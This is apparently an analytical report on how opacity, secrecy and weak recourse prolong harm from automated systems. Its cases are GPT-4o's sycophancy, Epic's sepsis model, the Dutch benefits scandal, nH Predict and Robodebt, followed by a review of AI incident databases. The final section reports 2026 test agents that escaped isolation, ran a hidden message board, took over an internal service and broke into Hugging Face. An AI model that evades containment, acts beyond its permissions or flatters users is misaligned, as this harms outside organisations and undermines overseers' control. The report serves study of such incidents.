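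The model was opaque because of its technical complexity. OpenAI had full access to it but could not tell from its weights how it would treat people. If it could have, it would probably have caught the problem before release. Testers could also have checked for the problem with much less effort by showing the model a weak business plan, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the replies. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and will let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the metrics look good.

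A test like that can only catch a failure somebody has thought of, and OpenAI accepts that its evaluations won't catch everything. This episode was short because the fault was visible in ordinary conversations and one company could replace the model for everyone.

### Finding: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. A fault in such a model is much harder to notice than flattery. A doctor who treats a sepsis patient the model did not flag cannot tell from that one case how often the model misses patients. To find out, someone has to compare thousands of scores with the patients' outcomes.

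In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. By then, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The researchers checked the model's scores against actual sepsis cases in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

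The Michigan team measured accuracy partly by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents and earlier reports had given values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

At the hospital's own alert threshold, the model gave no alert in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, a sensitivity of 33%. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the cases it caught were ones where clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, which is when an alert is most useful. The study did not measure how many patients were harmed as a result, and clinicians could still recognise sepsis without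 an alert.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and had counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score, which is then counted as a successful prediction of something the doctor already suspected. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that in a later study there, the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

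Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It said the hospital had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do first. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula, its inputs and its accuracy figures. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong given its definition of sepsis, but thought the definition was of little use to doctors or patients.

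Epic had a point about the formula. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the first version was a regression with fixed coefficients. That is essentially a weighted sum, so technical complexity was not the main obstacle. Outsiders lacked evidence of how well the model worked because of secrecy, and many hospitals either lacked the expertise to check or had it and did not use it. A trained reader who saw antibiotics among the inputs might well have become suspicious, but nobody could have worked out the 33% from the formula. A published test on real patients would have shortened the three years between release and validation far more than a simpler model would.

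One such test would not have shown how well the model worked at every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could therefore have bought the model because of an accurate figure from elsewhere and found it nearly useless for its own patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a newer definition of sepsis and training on each hospital's own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13%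 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The new version combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the old version's weighted sum, but it was more accurate at every site. A hospital that kept the old version because it was easier to interpret would therefore have had less accurate predictions.

More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. The US government's health technology office (ASTP/ONC) has proposed to drop a requirement for AI "model cards" in certified health software in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The California Attorney General (2026) compares these cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal.

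### Contesting: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People need to know what they are accused of before they can contest it. The Dutch tax authorities paid childcare benefits in advance and checked the details later, so a mistake on a form could leave the recipient owing money. From 2013 they used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications staff should examine.

The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its investigation of the model in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax office had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard with points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. The model used the points to give each application a risk score between 0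 and 1. Every month caseworkers received the 100 applications with the highest scores, but they could not see which indicators had raised a score.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it got a higher score, though this alone was never enough to make the score high. Scorecards and training records show that the tax office used this indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the office said it had done so since 2013. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. In November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the handling of nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

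Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials suspended the parents' payments and asked for more evidence, but parents who asked what was missing or wrong often got no answer. The tax office could demand all of the money back over a missing signature or a late payment of the family's own share of the costs. If officials labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Low-income families often owed the most because the state had covered up to 96% of their childcare costs.

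By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. The government had also compensated about 70,000 children. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet fell the next month.

The model was not responsible for all of this. Amnesty itself calls it a small but important part of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 7,200 in six years, while the scandal affected tens of thousands of families. The actual number of selected applications may be higher, because the tax office also said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8. Still, many families probably came under suspicion in other ways. Investigators of organised fraud, for instance, often targeted whole childcare organisations.

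The model was a black box to caseworkers, largely by the tax office's choice. The tax office could have shown them the information in the scorecards, which listed every indicator and its points. The data protection authority obtained eight of these scorecards. The tax office was not open with the authority either. In July 2017 it wrote that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and the director of its benefits department did not admit until April 2019 that this was not the whole truth.

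A parent who learned that nationality had counted against them could have complained of discrimination years earlier. But learning only about a missing signature would not have spared a parent from repaying everything, because the tax office applied the rules so strictly. Openness would have helped against the discrimination and the long uncertainty, but much less against the harsh repayment demands. A second parliamentary inquiry's warning was about officials, not software. It concluded that the same thing could happen again unless officials fundamentally changed how they regard people's constitutional rights, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

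### Correcting: nH Predict and the missing denominator

A company may have the information needed to correct an error while patients, courts and regulators do not. Critics say this is true of nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, which uses it for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans within America's public health insurance for older people. In 2023 the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the tool to deny care that its policies covered.

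UnitedHealth denies this. In Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its Optum division described the tool as a guide to what help a patient may need and said that coverage decisions follow government criteria and the terms of the plan. By August 2026, no court had ruled on who was right, and the company was still seeking to change its formal answer to the complaint, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Notice of Hearing on Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026).

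Outside the lawsuit, a US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's rate of denials for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using nH Predict in 2019. That doesn't establish that the tool caused the increase, or that the additional denials were wrong. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay by the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone, mentions a report by the news outlet STAT that managers told clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the prediction, whatever their formal authority.

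The plaintiffs in the lawsuit also say that about nine in ten of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that fewer than one in 500 patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal fewer than 200 of every 100,000 denials and win at most about 180 of those appeals. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than 90%, because patients who appeal may have unusually strong cases.

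Let *q* be the share of wrong denials among those that nobody appealed. Taking 200 appeals and counting each reversal as a wrong denial, the total is

*W* = 180 + 99,800 × *q*.

If everyone with a good case appealed, *q* is zero and there were 180 wrong denials. If the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases, *q* is 0.9 and there were 90,000. *q* could be even higher, but only if the people who didn't appeal had better cases than those who did. The alleged figures are therefore compatible with a tool that makes very few mistakes and with one that is nearly always wrong when it leads to a denial.

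To narrow this range, someone would have to review the denials that nobody appealed, and the company holds those records. Independent doctors could do this without knowing how nH Predict works. If they reviewed 400 of these denials, chosen at random, and judged 40 to be wrong, they would estimate *q* at 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points, which puts the total between roughly 7,000 and 13,000.

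The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, partly grants the plaintiffs' request. UnitedHealth must produce documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement. It must also produce records from its internal AI Review Board and documents on how the company assessed and paid the staff who recommend care. Many of the requests go back to 2017 so that the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after it introduced the tool.

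But UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code, the data, or the rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. The court was not persuaded that these were relevant to the remaining claims, which are about contracts. UnitedHealth had told its members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the question is whether they did. Internal emails and staff targets could be better evidence of that than code. However, the order doesn't require anyone to review a sample of unappealed denials, so *q* may remain unknown unless the company has already studied it.

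Correction through the courts has also been slow. The journalist John Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that UnitedHealth got 30 more days to hand over the records because of their volume and complexity. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted another short extension in May, in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

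Deliberate secrecy is the main form of opacity in this case. Cofone argues that publishing figures such as denial and reversal rates would have exposed the problem years earlier without revealing proprietary code. This seems right about nH Predict, however strong the company's claim to trade secrets in the software may be. But Cofone goes too far in concluding that algorithmic opacity "isn't a fact about technology", because secrecy doesn't explain why OpenAI itself missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

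### Robodebt: harm from a formula anyone could read

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best reason to doubt that opaque technology is the main problem. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used an automated process to reclaim money from people who had received social security. The process used no trained model. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

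Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the total of A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, including those in which the student earned nothing. The student appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and receives a demand for money.

Income averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, as an expert witness to the later public inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. An annual total can show that a case is worth checking, but not what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

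The harm was at least as great as in the Dutch scandal. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In its final report, the inquiry called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

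People foresaw, found and contested the error in Robodebt. BTW Media's account of the inquiry notes that officials recognised while designing the policy that it needed a change in the law, but they went ahead without one. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government kept using it for everyone else. It stopped in November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful.

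Better interpretability would not have helped these people, because there was nothing to interpret. They needed a ruling in one case to apply to all the others, and someone with the power to stop the scheme while the courts considered it. Secrecy about the officials' early legal doubts, though not about the formula, may have played a part. If those doubts had been public, a case might have reached the Federal Court much sooner. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the inquiry's 57 recommendations included a body to monitor automated decisions across government.

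Because the formula was simple, critics could use a payslip and a calculator to show why it failed, without the government's permission. The remedy was also easier, because once the government accepted that averaging was the fault, it could identify the debts that relied on it and reduce them to zero. If a court eventually finds that nH Predict led to wrongful denials, somebody will have to work out which denials those were, perhaps patient by patient.

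In the Dutch, UnitedHealth and Robodebt cases, secrecy and the lack of effective recourse prolonged the harm, or the dispute about it, more than technical complexity did. Complexity was the main obstacle only in the GPT-4o case, and OpenAI withdrew that update within days. Governments therefore have good reason to start by requiring performance figures, access to records and working appeals, which they can do without waiting for advances in interpretability.

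These cases are weaker evidence that complexity matters little. People know about them because someone found the error, so errors that complexity hides well are likely to be missing from the list. Apart from GPT-4o, the systems here whose design is public were also fairly simple: a weighted sum, a scorecard and an average. The AI agents that acted on outside systems without permission in 2026 were built on large language models, which have no scorecard that a regulator could demand.

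## How AI incidents are recorded and what the records show

Single cases can show that AI systems have harmed people, but not how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common. For that, lawmakers and researchers use incident databases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, relies mainly on the AI Incident Database (AIID) for incident data. The AIID grew out of McGregor's proposal. The report gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Interpreting that rise requires knowing how events get into the database, which events are never included, and how much more people used AI in 2025.

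### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups news articles about the same event under one incident and calls the articles "reports". *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey that punctured a can of bear repellent, sending 24 workers to hospital. One article's headline gives that figure, while another's gives the 54 workers who needed treatment. The paper's data from the AIID had 3,805 reports for 815 incidents, or nearly five each, so mistaking reports for incidents would greatly inflate the count.

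Events reach the AIID when someone sends in a source, usually a news article. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of the 123 found the articles in their ordinary reading, though some also ran searches or set up alerts. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what these contributors read.

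A human editor then decides whether the source describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. The source must describe a specific event with harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, though the system need not be the only cause. If a company collects staff data to train an AI system and the data leak because of an ordinary access-control problem, the leak doesn't qualify, since no AI system helped to cause it. An outage qualifies only if it has serious consequences, however many users complain. When a source describes a danger but no event, the editor files it as an "issue", which isn't included in the incident count.

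The editor also checks whether the database already has the event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editor adds the regulator's notice to the existing record. Editors use some judgement and may record both a deepfake campaign and a notable episode within it. The finished record has a title, a summary of about 500 characters, and labels for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Editors don't investigate whether the claims are true, which is why many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

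The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and if most articles in a group get a different label from the group's, the group takes that label. Another model writes a summary and adds details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries closest in meaning to the new one, and a model checks whether any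 of them belong together.

The OECD monitor's software collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be counted as separate events. A death, the family's lawsuit two months later and a settlement the following year could become three incidents in the monitor but would be only one in the AIID.

Another collection, AIAAIC (short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), works more like the AIID. Members of the public submit cases based on media coverage and editors check them, according to Lupo's *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its labels have been simpler than the AIID's. According to *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), AIAAIC recorded the organisation operating a system, while the AIID also recorded the developer and how autonomously the system worked.

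The MIT AI Incident Tracker mainly labels incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, explain that it uses two taxonomies from the MIT AI Risk Repository. One classifies the cause by whether a person or an AI system acted, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. The other sorts the harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Labelling incidents by hand is slow, so some researchers now use language models to do it. The tool described in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* writes a short justification for every label, which helps people trace its mistakes. Its developers acknowledge that it still misclassifies some incidents.

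### Whether a near miss counts

Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send money, but a bank employee stops the payment. Whether this counts as an AI incident depends on the database. No definition was generally accepted as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

| Collection | Who screens | Where a near miss goes |
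|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors | With incidents, if something outside the system prevented the harm |
| OECD monitor | Language models | With hazards, alongside other plausible dangers |
| AIAAIC | Human editors | With incidents, alongside other events that could cause harm |

The AIID would count the attempted fraud because the bank employee was independent of the voice-cloning tool. It usually doesn't count cases where a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. This keeps routine successes out of the database, but it also means the records don't show how often safeguards were needed.

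The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, so the stopped payment would be a hazard. Hazards are a much broader group than near misses, because they include any event in which an AI system "could plausibly lead" to harm, even if nobody came close to getting hurt.

AIAAIC's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers an event that "causes or potentially causes harm", but only if it becomes public. The other databases in practice also record only public events, because they rely on published sources. Most laws that require companies to report incidents use narrower definitions.

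Published sources sometimes don't establish whether harm occurred. Coders who labelled 100 early incidents in the AI Incident Database found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and could not tell in the other 44.

### What the current totals count

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 233 and 362 | AIID incidents in 2024 and 2025, near misses included |
| 435 | OECD incidents in January 2026 alone, without hazards |
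| 1,460 | All AIID incidents by mid-2026 |
| 9,218 and 5,312 | All OECD incidents and all OECD hazards by mid-2026 |
| 9,001 | Incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026 in the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD collections, after merging duplicates |

The OECD monitor had a record month in January 2026. Its monthly count averaged 326 over six months, which is close to the AIID's total for all of 2025. The AIID's yearly totals change later because its editors keep adding older events.

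Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compiled the 9,001 incidents for *Whose Risks Count?*. They checked whether each OECD record described actual harm that an AI system had contributed to, then grouped records of the same event across the three databases. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 incidents, and the OECD monitor added 6,129. The monitor had listed 9,218 incidents some months earlier, so about a third or more of its entries seem to have duplicated another record or failed the check for harm.

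Duplicates can have a much larger effect when the question is narrow. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

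A single record can also cover a great many people. The same search of the AIID found 12 matching incidents for 2025, which the researchers' software estimated to involve between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Two records account for almost all of those instances, one of which is about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

### Which harms and victims appear most often

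Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the AIID's several taxonomies to every incident, so the full database can't provide a reliable ranking of harms. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which can fall simply because journalists wrote more about something else.

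Stanford HAI highlights three incidents from 2025. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, praised Hitler after an update that relaxed its filters. Fraudsters used deepfakes of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a relationship with him. Scammers copied the website of Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer, and stole shoppers' card details. In the two frauds, the AI tools apparently did what the criminals wanted, so a better understanding of how the models worked would have done little to help the victims.

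*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. For each incident, the researchers recorded the main type of harm to the child and the failure most directly involved.

The most common harms were to children's dignity and identity (475 incidents), mainly sexualisation (316) and sexual exploitation (131). Psychological harm, including compulsive use and self-harm, came next with 409 incidents, and physical harm accounted for 85. This ranking reflects what gets reported. Fake nude images of a classmate can lead to a police complaint and a news story, while a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event that anyone reports.

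| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model or other technology | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Three of the cases show how the researchers chose these labels. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates, who had never used the app themselves. The researchers classified this as misuse. A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot persona on the service Character.AI. The researchers attributed this to a design that encouraged too much reliance on the chatbot or misleadingly made it seem human, a cause they place in the deployment group. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers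 classified this as a technical failure.

But the Baltimore case could easily have gone into the deployment group, because nobody had to confirm the alert before armed police responded. The coders often disagreed about failures. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually want more than 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional.

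### Why some harms never become records

Before an event appears in a database, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record, and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues list these six stages and point out that biases at different stages multiply.

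Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a robotaxi crash has an 80% chance of getting through each of the six stages and an unfair credit refusal has a 50% chance. The crash then has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of getting through all six, and the refusal has a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶). The crash is about 17 times as likely to enter the database, though the difference at each stage is modest.

Mengesha and colleagues give an example of an event likely to go unrecorded. A credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language penalises people from certain postcodes, but no applicant can afford to sue and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. A shocking chatbot reply in English is much more likely to enter the databases, because users share it and the company may have to respond publicly.

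Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to under-represent harm inside private organisations and in everyday administration. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves report fewer than 2% of incidents, so their reports rarely fill these gaps.

The AIID's rules also tend to leave harm that shows up only in statistics out of the incident count. By default, editors file a study as an issue rather than an incident if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events. A study like the one at the University of Michigan, which counted the sepsis cases that Epic's model missed, would therefore not add to the number of incidents unless a source described individual cases. Editors can depart from this default, but it disadvantages the kind of evidence that best reveals hidden faults.

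### What a 55% rise could mean

The AI Incident Database cites aviation deaths per passenger mile, but its own yearly totals are counts, with nothing to divide them by. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that affect a count like this. If *U* is the amount of AI use, *h* the number of harmful events per use, and *s* the share of those events that the database records, the number of recorded incidents is

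*N* = *U* × *h* × *s*.

From 2024 to 2025, *N* grew by a factor of 362/233, or about 1.55. The growth in use, in harm per use and in the share recorded must multiply to the same figure, which leaves many possibilities:

| If use of AI grew by | and the share recorded | then harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | stayed the same | rose 29% |
| 55% | stayed the same | stayed the same |
| 100% | stayed the same | fell 22% |
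| 100% | grew by 20% | fell 35% |

So if use grew by more than 55% and the database recorded at least as large a share of events as before, incidents per use fell. Chatbot use probably grew by much more than 55%. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 300 million to about 850 million during 2025. But the AIID also includes robotaxis, facial recognition and deepfake fraud, and no single measure of use covers them all. For fraud, the relevant measure would be the number of attempts, which criminals don't disclose. A lower rate also wouldn't necessarily mean less total harm. If use doubles while harm per use falls by 22%, total harm rises by 56%.

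Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to American users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of cases until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. These estimates imply about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of two-thirds, even though the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%.

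The totals are rough. OpenAI tested its models on challenging conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones was probably lower, and other companies' chatbots may have behaved differently. When the researchers allowed for errors in their estimates, they gave a 59% probability that use was growing while the rate fell, and a 10% probability that the rate was rising. In the remaining 32%, at least one trend was too flat to classify. Still, the estimate is useful because it puts the number of bad responses in the millions, while the databases contain only a handful of individual cases.

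### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are one of the few uses of AI for which anyone can calculate a reasonable incident rate. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes, so a crash can enter the record even if no journalist hears about it. For vehicles that drive themselves, the order applies if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash was serious enough, such as one that set off an airbag, put someone in hospital, or involved a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

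Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property but injured no one. They estimated that automated vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes therefore nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

The crash figures are fairly solid, although two companies may report the same crash. The mileage is less certain because the order doesn't supply it. For 2025, the researchers started from public statements by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, which imply that it had driven about 170 million miles in total by December. To estimate mileage for the whole industry, they assumed Waymo's share was the average of two sources' figures, 49% and 68%. With 49%, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and with 68% it would be about 7.5. Both are below the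 estimate for 2024, so the rate fell under either assumption, but the size of the fall depends on which share is right.

To show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, a researcher needs a human crash rate for similar roads and the same kinds of crash. A falling crash rate for automated vehicles isn't enough. People often don't report a scraped bumper, whereas a robotaxi company may have to, so a comparison of all crashes would undercount those by human drivers. A comparison limited to crashes that set off an airbag would be fairer because few of those go unrecorded, but they are rarer, so measuring their rate takes many more miles of driving. Robotaxis might still look safer than they are if they mostly drive on easier roads or in good weather.

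Mengesha and colleagues add that the harm from automated vehicles should be compared with the crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips. The same reasoning applies to other uses of AI. A database of medical AI errors, for example, leaves out the errors doctors would have made without the AI.

### How many incidents turn on opacity

Lupo argues that incidents can help people understand opaque AI systems, because investigations after an accident reveal how a complicated technology works, including details its makers kept secret. But AI incident databases depend on what journalists find out, and journalists rarely have the access that air-crash investigators have.

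In the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, one of those on the AIID, coders record what a system was for, which technology it used and which technical cause made it fail, and they mark each label as "known" or "potential". For the weapons detector near Baltimore, the goal is obvious and the technology is easy to guess. But the detector might have mistaken the crisps for a gun because its training data contained too few similar images, or because someone had set it to raise an alert on weak evidence. A news report is unlikely to show which, so coders could at best label the cause "potential". If most labels are of that kind, a percentage calculated from them mainly summarises coders' guesses.

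Opacity is also hard to label as a cause of an incident, because it usually hides an error rather than causes it. To judge whether opacity mattered, people classifying incidents would often need internal records, like the scorecards in the Dutch benefits scandal.

The study of children's incidents suggests how uncertain a percentage would be. If technical complexity mattered only where the main failure was technical, it could have played a part in at most 15% of the 1,331 incidents. But another 398 fall under "violation of contextual norms", the largest category in the deployment group. One example is Snap's chatbot My AI, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers treat this as a poor choice of setting rather than a defect in the model. It could equally be a failure to predict what a model would say to children, which is a problem of complexity.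 If all 398 incidents involved such a failure, the maximum would rise from 15% to 45%. Neither figure accounts for secrecy, which could have made any of these incidents worse.

A more reliable figure would require a random sample of incidents and access to the developers' and deployers' internal records for each. Even then, it would probably be too low for AI harm as a whole, because the errors that opacity makes hardest to detect are the least likely to be recorded in a database.

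## AI agents that acted on outside systems without permission in 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by acting on computers, for instance by running programs or opening websites, often for hours without a person checking each step. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems or used them without permission, mostly during tests. Incident databases usually rely only on news reports, but in these cases the developers had kept a record of the agents' actions and visible reasoning, and in the largest case they let outside researchers read much of it. Researchers can also use these records to compare the date of an event with the dates when the developer, the affected organisation and the public found out.

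### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, AI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out how capable its models were. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, also took part.

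These are the main dates in OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down |
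| 7 July | Tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face was at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI had three warnings before the attack, the first more than six weeks earlier. One team saw the message board in May, and on-call staff found it again in June. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the board, so they treated the problem as a security fault in one service. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have led it to respond earlier.

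Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible but could not identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying the FBI already knew of the break-in when OpenAI noticed its agent's part in it.

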